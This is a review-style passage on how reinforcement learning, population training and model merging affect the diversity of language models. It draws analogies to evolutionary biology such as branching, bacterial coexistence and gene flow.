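Pass@k measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. One that solves every problem 20% of the time scores 20% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@16. A high pass@k doesn't necessarily mean that a model's solutions are varied, because a model that knows only one solution to each problem, but always gives it, scores 100% for every k.

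Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, found that the two scores moved in opposite directions. They trained an eight-billion-weight model on the MATH-500 problems without showing it any solutions. For each problem, training treated the model's most common answer as correct, so common answers became more common, much as they did with the agreement reward in Pu and colleagues' experiments.

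Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.8% to 63.8%, but pass@16 fell from 79.8% to 76.4%. Pass@16 also fell from 13.5% to 10.8% on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a hard American mathematics contest. That is a loss of less than one problem, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a four-billion-weight model had a larger drop on AIME24 after similar training, from 32.4% to 23.2%.

The eight-billion-weight model's largest drop was on GPQA, a science test, where its pass@16 fell from 85.7% to 71.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The drop shows that the model's answers became less varied, but doesn't show a loss of scientific knowledge.

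The majority reward is frequency-dependent because it favors the model's most common answer, which makes it a harsher test of diversity than training with checked answers. Even so, 30 steps of training raised a 35-billion-weight model's AIME24 pass@16 from 80.8% to 86.2%, so training on majority answers doesn't always reduce coverage, at least early on.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

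The effect on diversity is harder to judge when models are trained on checked answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight original model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

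A model can reach the right number by luck if it tries often enough. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for 23 of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

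In evolutionary terms, Yue and colleagues' claim is that reinforcement learning changes how common existing variants are but adds few new ones. Researchers have since run experiments to find out where the improvement comes from and what happens to the missing answers.

#### Finishing, reliability and reach

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. The starting models had already been trained to reason at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the length limit more often, being right more often once finished, and "reach". Reach counts the problems that training gained minus those it lost, where a problem is gained or lost if one model solves it and the other completes eight attempts and gets them all wrong.

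Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five of these successes held up.

When answers had to fit within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whether a model finished its answer accounted for 82% of the changes in score. On one set of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. The original models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens, so much of the apparent gap in ability came from the trained models having learned to finish sooner.

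Eight attempts are too few to establish that a model could never solve a problem. This makes Yang's low figure for reach more striking, because the original models might solve some of the problems behind the remaining gains if given more attempts.

#### A few borrowed words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how many of a trained model's choices matter. They generated answers with the original four-billion-weight model, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The top choices differed at about 4% of positions.

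On 120 AIME problems, the original model had a pass@1 of 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, which is about 90% of the trained model's gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%.

With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. So it's possible to get most of the accuracy gain while losing less variety than the trained model did. But the combination runs both models at every position, so each attempt takes much more computation, and the comparison doesn't show that the combination would do better with the same computing power.

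#### Lost routes in Countdown

A model could stop producing a solution because it can no longer complete it or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026) separated these possibilities in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown puzzles, for which a computer can list every solution. They trained a three-billion-weight model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles.

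| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

After training, the model could solve more than the original model but less than it could at step 50. The original model seldom wrote answers in a valid format, so early training increased both pass@256 and the number of solutions. Between steps 50 and 275, the share of solutions fell by 67%.

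The final model could still produce some of the missing solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied a neglected opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it completed a solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. With the same help, the model at step 50 succeeded 11.3% of the time. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

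Variety lost from a policy can be recovered, whereas the genes of light moths are gone once the last one dies. A language model can keep the ability to produce an answer after the answer has become too rare to sample, and a suitable prompt or a change to the weights can bring it back. Zhou and Li recovered 37% more solutions, with no loss in pass@1, by blending the model's later layers with those from step 50 of training.

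#### Cases where coverage grows

Reinforcement learning can be part of a process that extends a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond a model's limits. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

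This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. In a natural population, migrants can similarly bring in types that local selection could not favour because they were absent.

Other researchers have reported that very long training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison includes ProRL v2, a model from that line of work. At its own training limit, the model's entire gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. This result covers only one model and one subject, so it doesn't settle the question.

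The evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues' claim that standard reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities much more than it creates new ones, at least in models with up to 32 billion weights. But the evidence doesn't establish a hard limit. Coverage can grow when training supplies new variation or fixes a basic obstacle such as formatting, and a longer or larger run may find answers that a few hundred samples from the original model would miss.

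### Keeping variety within one model

A simple remedy for lost diversity is to reward randomness, but a model can also become more random by making more kinds of mistakes. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for unlikely answers helped on Countdown, where puzzles have many solutions, and hurt on MATH-500, where problems have fewer. A penalty for unlikely answers had the opposite effects.

They therefore add the bonus only to right answers. If π₀ is an answer's probability under the original model, a right answer earns

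1 − γ log π₀

and a wrong one still earns zero. In the earlier example, A was ten times as common as B. If the program finds both and γ is half the KL penalty's coefficient, the ratio falls to the square root of ten, about 3.2. Gai and colleagues call this differential smoothing and report improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k in models with up to eight billion weights.

This bonus favours answers that were rare before training, and it stays fixed even if they become common. Lochab and colleagues instead adjust the reward to the model's current distribution, so that a right answer earns more when the model underuses it. Their method raised AIME24 pass@64 by up to ten points over GRPO.

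#### Novelty rewards

Zhou and colleagues' EVOL-RL combines majority voting with a reward for novelty. For each problem, the program:

1. Samples a group of answers and finds the most common final answer.
2. Converts the reasoning in each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar reasoning has similar numbers.
3. Scores novelty as 1 minus the average of two similarities, one to the typical answer on the same side of the vote and one to the closest answer anywhere in the group.
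4. Gives majority answers a reward between 0.5 and 1, minority answers between −1 and −0.5, and invalid answers −1, with the more novel answers higher in each range.

Because the reward ranges for majority and minority answers don't overlap, a novel minority answer can never score higher than an unoriginal majority one. Within each range, an answer's reward falls when other answers resemble it, much like the rarity penalty that kept A and B in a stable mixture. GRPO tends to cancel such penalties, but the effect is weak here because each group has 32 answers.

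After training a four-billion-weight model on a separate set of MATH problems, Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with majority voting alone:

| | AIME24 pass@1 | AIME24 pass@16 | AIME25 pass@1 | AIME25 pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting | 12.1% | 23.2% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.7% | 47.6% | 17.5% | 39.9% |

Training with majority voting had lowered the eight-billion-weight model's AIME24 pass@16 to 10.8%. With EVOL-RL instead, the model reached 30.3%, and its MATH-500 pass@1 was almost the same as with majority voting.

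Novelty is only one cause of these gains. EVOL-RL also includes a general bonus for randomness and a setting that lets training reinforce rare successful answers more strongly. When the four-billion-weight model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered AIME24 pass@16 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME24, removing the bonus for randomness hurt performance more than removing the novelty reward. Answers also became much longer with EVOL-RL, which may have helped the model reason better.

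Some of the extra variety was in mathematical methods. Another language model compared pairs of correct answers to AIME24 problems and classified 22.2% as using different approaches after training, up from 11.1% before. But the comparison covered only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

Variety also helped when the majority was wrong, because a right minority answer can replace the majority later only if the model still produces it. At step 40, 45% of groups with a wrong majority still contained a right answer, with or without the novelty reward. By step 105, this share had risen to 55.5% with EVOL-RL and fallen to 38.3% with majority voting alone.

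Zhou and colleagues also added the same components to ordinary GRPO with checked answers. AIME24 pass@16 rose by 12.7 points and pass@1 by 8.5 points compared with GRPO alone, so the components help even when there is no flawed reward to correct.

### Quality-diversity search and RePPO

Novelty rewards keep several kinds of answer inside one model. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different. MAP-Elites, one such method, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each. For a walking robot, the cells might group gaits by how often each foot touches the ground. A new hopping gait competes only with the best existing hopping gait, so a faster walking gait can't displace it.

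The number of cells grows quickly with the number of behavioural measures. Four measures with ten divisions each give 10,000 cells, and filling them with language models would take a great deal of compute. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePPO, a method that needs less compute. It trains a small population together and pushes the members apart in behaviour.

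RePPO starts from an objective that adds up the quality of every model and subtracts a penalty for each pair of good models that behave alike:

S = Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The first sum covers every model and the second every pair. Here f is a model's quality, such as its success rate, b is a list of numbers that describes its behaviour, and ℓ sets the distance over which models repel one another. Suppose two models each have a quality of 0.5:

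| Distance in behaviour | Total quality | Penalty | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2ℓ | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An identical second model adds nothing to the objective, while a sufficiently different one counts almost in full.

Hedayatian and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of behaviour, each model can follow this objective through ordinary reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward:

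adjusted reward = W × task reward + c · m

where m records the behaviour at each step and c points away from similar, high-quality models. But the formula for W causes trouble when models are close together. For five identical models of equal quality, W is −1, so each would earn more by doing the task worse. RePPO therefore fixes W at 1 and limits the strength of the repulsion. It no longer follows the original objective exactly, but it never rewards failure at the task for its own sake.

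#### Five ways of writing a solution

Hedayatian and colleagues trained five adapters on each of two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They measured behaviour by how much correct solutions used Python code, mathematical typesetting, formatted text and explicit checks of the work.

They compared RePPO with five independently trained adapters. The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours, here between one and five. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which of the five adapters had written a solution. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

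| Model and training | Pass@1 | Vendi Score | Author identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The five adapters trained separately, so none could replace another and no diversity was lost through copying. They still adapted in the same way and ended up with nearly the same average style. Repulsion roughly doubled the effective number of styles but lowered accuracy by about one point.

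The adapters differed mostly in presentation. One Qwen3 adapter added Python code to its solutions, another wrote itemized lists, and two used plain prose. Despite this variety in style, the RePPO adapters together solved only about as many problems as the independent ones. To encourage different mathematical strategies, developers would need to measure strategies, which is much harder than counting code or symbols.

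When the measures capture something useful, repulsion can help. In Seaquest, a video game about a submarine, Hedayatian and colleagues measured where each program spent its time. All the independently trained programs stayed near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some of its programs towards the surface, and in four of five runs the best of those outscored every independently trained program.

RePPO restores an advantage for rare behaviour among models, but like AlphaStar's league, it has no differential reproduction. A model that others outperform changes its behaviour and stays in the population.

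### Models that train on one another's output

Models can also affect one another through their training data, because developers train new models on internet text that includes the output of earlier ones. A model that repeatedly trains on its own output tends to lose rare patterns and accumulate errors, a problem known as model collapse. As with genetic drift, a pattern left out of one generation's sample by chance may be missing from all later generations.

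Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They used sets of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models with about 125 million weights each. All the models in a set started as identical copies. Every set had the same total amount of training data, so each model in a larger set received less data.

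In the first round, each model trained on its own portion of Wikipedia text and then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models and trained them again. They repeated the process for ten rounds and tested the models on the original Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next.

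A single model did best only in the short term, for up to three rounds with one family of models and two with another. Over all ten rounds, a set of four models had the lowest average perplexity. The set of 16 began badly because each model had little data, but it improved over time. Larger models made collapse worse in the less diverse sets and increased the benefit of having more models. Having more models still helped when Hodel and West replaced 10% of the generated text with original text in each round.

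They suggest that models with different training data can correct one another's errors. However, the experiment defined diversity as the number of models, not by differences in their behaviour. Models in larger sets also trained on less generated text per round, so they may have deteriorated more slowly partly because each changed less. Training several models on identical data, with portions the same size as in the varied sets, would help separate the effect of varied data from that of smaller portions.

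## Speciation and model merging

The models in Hodel and West's experiment influenced one another only through the text they generated. Developers can also combine models directly by mixing their weights, much as breeding mixes the genes of two animals. Both methods work only while the two models or animals are compatible.

Speciation occurs when one population splits into groups that no longer exchange genes. Groups can become very different without becoming separate species. Suppose light moths live on one island and dark moths on another. If a storm carried some dark moths across and they bred freely with the light ones, the two groups would soon merge again. If the groups had become separate species, they could share an island and remain distinct.

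Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so biologists often need a different test for them. *Beware batch culture*, a study of how bacteria diversify in the laboratory, uses one from the microbiologist Frederick Cohan. Under this test, two groups are separate "ecotypes" if each forms its own branch of the family tree, they occupy different niches, and a highly successful mutant in one group displaces only members of that group.

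### Splitting on a single peak

A population can split when it sits across a mountain pass, as Sourbut's critic pointed out, but it can also split at the top of a single mountain, through evolutionary branching. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2010) describes how. The population first climbs to a point where selection no longer pushes it in either direction. Rare variants on both sides of that point then do better than the common type, so the population divides into two groups that move apart.

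The standard model involves competition for resources. Imagine an island with seeds of many sizes, where each bird eats mainly the seeds that suit its beak. Let x be the difference in millimetres between a bird's beak and the size that suits the most plentiful seeds. Two curves describe the island:

K(x) = K₀ exp(−x² / 2σ_K²)
α(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ_α²)

K(x) is the number of birds the island can support if they all have beak x. α(x, y) is the strength of competition between birds with beaks x and y, which is 1 for identical beaks and falls towards zero as they become more different. The range of usable seeds is therefore σ_K, and the range of beaks that a bird competes with is σ_α. If a few birds with beak y appear among residents with beak x, their growth rate is

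f = 1 − α(y, x) × K(x) / K(y)

Suppose the island can support 1,000 birds with the best beak size, σ_K is 2 mm and σ_α is 1 mm. If all the residents' beaks are 2 mm too large, a mutant with a beak 0.1 mm smaller has a growth rate of +0.05, while one with a beak 0.1 mm larger has a growth rate of −0.05. Beaks therefore shrink towards the best size.

When all the birds have reached that size, the fate of a mutant with a beak 1 mm larger or smaller depends on how widely birds compete:

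| Range of competition (σ_α) | Competition from each resident | Mutant's growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mm | 0.61 | +0.31 |
| 3 mm | 0.95 | −0.07 |

The mutant has less food that suits it, so the island could support only 882 birds of its kind. With narrow competition, though, it avoids about 40% of the competition that the residents face from one another, which more than makes up for the smaller food supply.

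Whether the population splits depends on the curvature of the mutant's growth rate at the best beak size, which is 1/σ_α² − 1/σ_K². If competition is narrower than the range of resources (σ_α < σ_K), the curvature is positive. The common type is then at the bottom of a fitness valley, even though the island could support more of it than of any other type, and the population splits. If competition is wider, the common type is at a fitness peak and the population stays there.

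In this example, the two groups move apart until each is about 1 mm from the original size. The population is then about 1,550 birds, because the two groups together use more of the seeds than a single type did. Either group may later split again.

Doebeli and Ispolatov also found that a population at a fitness peak can sometimes split in two. When both curves have flatter tops, variants on either side of the common type can't spread while they are very rare. But if enough of them arise by chance, the two kinds can together displace the common type and then evolve further apart.

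If every bird competed equally with every other, α would always be 1, and a mutant could spread only if the island could support more birds of its kind than of the existing kind. *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching* (2008) notes that evolution in this case favours the traits with the highest growth rate. The same is true of fine-tuning on a fixed reward. Developers who trained a population of models on such a reward would have no reason to expect the population to split on a peak, although it could still split at a mountain pass.

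Birds that branch into large-beaked and small-beaked groups are not yet separate species if they mate at random, because mixed pairs tend to have chicks with medium beaks. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes simulations in which animals come to choose mates in a way that matches how they feed. The population then separates into groups that rarely interbreed and use different resources.

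### Two kinds of bacteria in one flask

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to study evolution in the laboratory. These bacteria cannot exchange genes, he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so mutation supplies all the variation. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, and then go without food until the next transfer.

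*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that 9 of the 12 populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, even though each population lived in one flask with one sugar. Biologists call the best-studied pair L and S, after the large and small colonies they form. L and S separated around generation 6,000 and still coexisted after generation 70,000.

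Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explain how L and S share the flask. L grows about 20% faster on fresh glucose, but its fast growth releases more acetate, a waste product that the bacteria can also eat. Fast-growing cells are slow to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out, which gives S a head start. Each type has an advantage when it is rare, because L leaves plenty of acetate for S when L is common, but when L is rare there is little acetate and L's faster growth on glucose matters more.

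To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues mixed L and S in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. All three mixtures settled into stable coexistence within days. They then added a large amount of acetate to some of the flasks, so that S no longer depended on L's waste, and L died out. L also died out when they replaced the glucose with glycerol, which the bacteria consume without releasing acetate. These are strong tests because removing the proposed cause of coexistence ended it. They covered only one of the nine populations, but the other eight pairs would be unlikely to coexist for so long without some similar advantage for the rarer lineage.

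In computer simulations of the same process, two types often coexisted, but adding a third always eliminated one of the three. Across 10,000 simulations with different starting types, evolution repeatedly produced the same pair, a very fast grower and a slower one. The model allows only one trade-off between growth on glucose and growth on acetate, so it doesn't rule out three types coexisting in real flasks.

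The bacteria created the second niche themselves. Lenski's team supplied glucose as the only food, and acetate became a second food source only because fast-growing cells released so much of it. An automatic checker for maths problems doesn't let a model create a new niche in this way, because the model's answers to one problem leave nothing behind that would make a different kind of answer more rewarding.

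Ascensao and colleagues also took L and S bacteria from fewer than 500 generations after the split, disabled almost every non-essential gene, one at a time, and measured how well each mutant grew. Even when L and S lived in the same flask, the effect of losing a gene in L was almost unrelated to its effect in S. The value of a mutation had come to depend heavily on the rest of the genome. Similarly, a weight that is useful in one neural network can be useless or harmful in another.

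### When two models can be averaged

The simplest way to mix two models of the same design is to average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. Researchers judge the result by its loss, a measure of error that training reduces. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between models A and B:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½ [L(A) + L(B)]

Here L is the loss, and varying λ from 0 to 1 traces the straight line from A's weights to B's. The barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two models. If the barrier is close to zero, every mixture on the line works about as well as the original models.

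Two networks can do exactly the same thing and still have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two neurons can turn any number into its absolute value, so that both 3 and −3 become 3. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs.

| | Neuron 1's weight | Neuron 2's weight | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
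| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, the first neuron handles positive numbers and the second negative ones. Network B has them the other way round, so averaging cancels everything out. Swapping B's neurons before averaging would make the two networks identical and remove the barrier. A layer of two neurons has only two possible orders, but a layer of ten has more than 3.6 million. Two networks that start from different random weights are very unlikely to end up with the same order.

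#### Shared early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested how much training two networks need to share. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same images in a different random order.

Copies made before any training started from the same weights, but mixtures of the two finished networks were generally no better than random guessing, except for the smallest network tested. When copies of a 20-layer network shared the first 3% of training, their mixtures made almost no more errors than the finished copies did. Copies of a 50-layer network that classified a larger set of images had to share the first 20%.

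Copies made later also have less time to diverge, so Frankle and colleagues gave some late copies a full course of training after the split. This made no difference. A likely explanation is that early training largely settles which neuron does what, and later training refines those roles without reassigning them.

Fine-tuned language models usually share far more than this, because developers start them from the same fully pretrained model. Developers can therefore often average the weights of models fine-tuned for different purposes. These models behave differently but can still be merged, just as the light and dark moths on separate islands can still interbreed.

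#### Matching independently trained models

A high barrier initially separates independently trained models, but researchers have learned to remove much of it. Language models are transformers, which have many more interchangeable arrangements than the tiny network above. For instance, one can rotate the internal signals that pass between a transformer's layers without changing the model's outputs, as long as one adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate.

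*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) compares ways of aligning two such models. "Weight matching" rearranges one model so that its weights are as close as possible to the other's. "Learned matching" uses gradient descent to find the rearrangement that gives the mixtures the lowest loss, and Li and Shen's version rearranges both models instead of one.

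| Method | Barrier for a language model (Pythia, 1 billion weights) | Barrier for an image classifier (ViT-Large) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.60 | 6.47 |
| Weight matching | 4.75 | 6.48 |
| Earlier learned matching | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Li and Shen's learned matching | 0.23 | 0.66 |

For the language model, a barrier of 4.60 means the worst mixture typically gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models do. With a barrier of 0.23, the probability is only about 20% lower. Weight matching, which works well for some simpler networks, did not lower the barrier here, so similarity between weights is a poor predictor of whether two transformers will mix well.

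The remaining barrier depends on more than model size. It stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size but from a different developer. Li and Shen suggest that training data and other details of training also matter. For smaller transformers that classify images, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that learned matching removed the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that averaging worked steadily better as networks were made wider, and that the averages of sufficiently wide networks matched the originals without any reordering.

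Some animals have much the same genes arranged differently on their chromosomes, which can make their hybrids infertile. Nobody can rearrange the chromosomes of a whole species, but a matching program can rearrange the weights of a network. Two models whose weights are useless when merged today may merge easily with a better matching method, so it is hard to say when they have become separate species.

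A low barrier shows only that mixtures aren't much worse than the originals. Li and Shen's models had all learned the same general task, so the result doesn't show that matching can combine the different skills of two independently trained models.

### Merging as recombination

Developers who merge models usually do want to combine different skills. A common method is task arithmetic, which treats whatever fine-tuning changed as something that one can add to another model. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ_A is the same model after fine-tuning on task A, the difference θ_A − θ₀ is the "task vector" for A. To combine two tasks, one adds both task vectors to the original weights, scaled by some factor s:

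merged model = θ₀ + s [(θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀)]

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and fine-tuning moves it to 0.56 in a maths model and 0.48 in a shopping model. The task vectors for this weight are +0.06 and −0.02. With s = 1, the merged weight is 0.54, and with s = ½ it is 0.52, the average of the two models' weights. Because the two changes have opposite signs, adding them offsets part of what each model learned. Researchers call this interference, and several merging methods are designed to reduce it, for example by randomly dropping many of the changes and enlarging the rest.

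*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that task vectors behave approximately like gradients. If fine-tuning is a single step of gradient descent, training on task A changes the weights by −η∇L_A and training on task B changes them by −η∇L_B, where η is the step size and L_A and L_B are the losses on the two tasks. Adding these two task vectors gives −η∇(L_A + L_B), exactly the step one model would have taken if it had trained on both tasks at once. With longer fine-tuning, the gradients change between steps, so the match is less exact.

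Merging two briefly fine-tuned models is nearly equivalent to training one model on a mixture of tasks. The process involves no competition in which the better specialist displaces the worse one.

Merging also differs from sexual reproduction in how it combines the parents. Offspring inherit each copy of a gene whole from one parent or the other, so a rare gene can pass through many generations unchanged. Averaging blends the parents' weights, and the averages of randomly chosen pairs have only half the population's variance in each weight. Without a source of new variation, ten generations of averaging would leave about a thousandth of the original variance. Methods that take each layer whole from one parent or the other lose variety more slowly and are closer to genetic recombination.

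#### Searching for a recipe

Developers who merge models must make many choices, such as how much of each model to use in each layer. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated these choices with evolutionary model merging. An evolutionary algorithm tries many merging recipes, scores the resulting models on a task, and concentrates the search around the recipes that work best.

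In this approach, the recipes form the population, and the original specialist models do not change. A recipe that scores poorly has little influence on later recipes, but the search never removes a specialist or trains its descendants further. It ends with a single merged model.

Scoring every candidate takes a lot of compute, because each recipe creates a new language model that has to answer many questions. Crisostomi's thesis includes a method that estimates a candidate's ability from a small, carefully chosen set of questions, which reduces the compute needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50 while preserving the quality of the result.

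### Competition and mate choice

Sakana AI later built a method that resembles natural selection more closely. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, call it M2N2. It keeps an archive of 15 or 20 models and repeats these steps:

1. Choose one parent from the archive, favouring models with high fitness.
2. Choose a second parent that does well where the first does badly.
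3. Pick a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. Mix the parents in that ratio before the point and in the reverse ratio after it.
4. Add the child to the archive if it is better than the worst member, which it replaces.

M2N2 calculates fitness by treating each training question as a limited resource. If answers are either right or wrong, each question is worth one point, which the models that answer it correctly share equally. Suppose there are ten questions. Models A and B both solve the first six, and model C solves the other four:

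| Model | Questions solved | Fitness with sharing | Attraction to A as a mate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 3 | |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary selection would remove C, the weakest model. With sharing, C is the fittest because no other model solves its questions. It is also the best model to merge with A, since A already solves every question that B does. If copies of C became common, they would split the same four points and lose their advantage. This is negative frequency dependence, which also benefits a bird whose beak suits seeds that other birds neglect.

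A model in the archive benefits when its rivals fail, but it can't make them fail because each model answers the questions separately. Competition therefore favours models that solve questions others can't, whereas the bullying hen was rewarded for harming its rivals.

#### Results

Abrantes and colleagues merged two language models with seven billion weights each, a mathematics specialist and an agent that could complete tasks on websites. They gave each merging method 1,000 evaluations and averaged the scores over three runs.

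| Model or method | School mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web agent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Recipe search with fixed layers | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The merged model kept nearly all of the agent's shopping ability but lost almost half of the specialist's mathematics score. This may be a good tradeoff for someone who needs one model to do both jobs, but the two original models used side by side would do better on both.

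Competition seems to have helped. The plain genetic algorithm, which combined models in the same way but did not make them share points, scored about three points lower than M2N2 without mate choice. Its archive also collapsed onto a single solution, while M2N2's archive kept covering most of the training questions. Abrantes and colleagues also describe mate choice as crucial, but here it added only half a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

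The benefit of competition was clearer in experiments that evolved small networks from random weights to recognize handwritten digits. The weaker the competition, the faster the networks improved at first and the sooner they got stuck at a worse result. Smaller archives had the same effect. The digit experiments also used random mutations, which don't work well on large models, so the language model experiment had none. Every model in the language model archive was a blend of the same two ancestors, and the search could only recombine what those two had learned.

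A further experiment merged four image generators, one of which worked with Japanese captions. The search used only Japanese captions, but the merged model also worked with English ones. Given the same caption in both languages, it produced two pictures that were more alike (0.79 on a scale where 1 is identical) than the Japanese generator's (0.70). Fine-tuning on Japanese alone might well have damaged the English ability, though the experiment didn't compare merging with fine-tuning.

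### Merging as gene flow

In nature, interbreeding between two groups, which biologists call gene flow, can prevent a population from splitting. Lenski's bacteria could split into L and S partly because they exchanged no genes. If they had mixed their genes thoroughly, many offspring would have been intermediates that grew more slowly on glucose than L and switched to acetate more slowly than S.

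Repeated merging has the same effect on models. Suppose two models drift one unit further apart in each round of training, and a partial merge then closes a share m of the gap between them. The gap left after each merge settles at (1 − m)/m units:

| Share of the gap closed in each round | Gap after many rounds |
| --- | --- |
| None | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 9 units |
| 50% | 1 unit |
| 100% | None |

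Even a weak merge limits how far the models can drift apart, and each complete merge turns them back into one model. Evolution strategies work similarly on a smaller scale, averaging away the differences between 30 copies at every step.

Whether merging restores population dynamics therefore depends on the rest of the procedure. Averaging a fixed set of specialists involves variation but no selection, because the developers choose each specialist's share. M2N2 has both, since models leave different numbers of descendants and new models replace old ones. But merging still tends to reduce variety, and M2N2 needs its competition for questions to counteract that.

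Abrantes and colleagues note that merging models becomes impractical when long, divergent fine-tuning takes them far from their common base. They suspect the cause is a difference in how the models represent information internally, but say there is no standard way to measure whether two models are compatible.

They also propose that models which evolve together will tend to stay compatible. A model that diverged too far to produce working offspring would stop improving and eventually lose its place in the archive. They suggest that researchers could instead add a measure of compatibility to mate choice, which would let several "species" of model develop, each merging only within its own group. They have not tested either idea.

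The first idea is plausible for M2N2's language models, which could leave descendants only by merging. It is less plausible where models can also reproduce alone, as in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' PopuLoRA, where adapters reproduce both alone and by crossover. A strong adapter that had become incompatible with all the others could still leave descendants by reproducing alone, as L and S did in Lenski's flasks.

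### Specialists in commercial training

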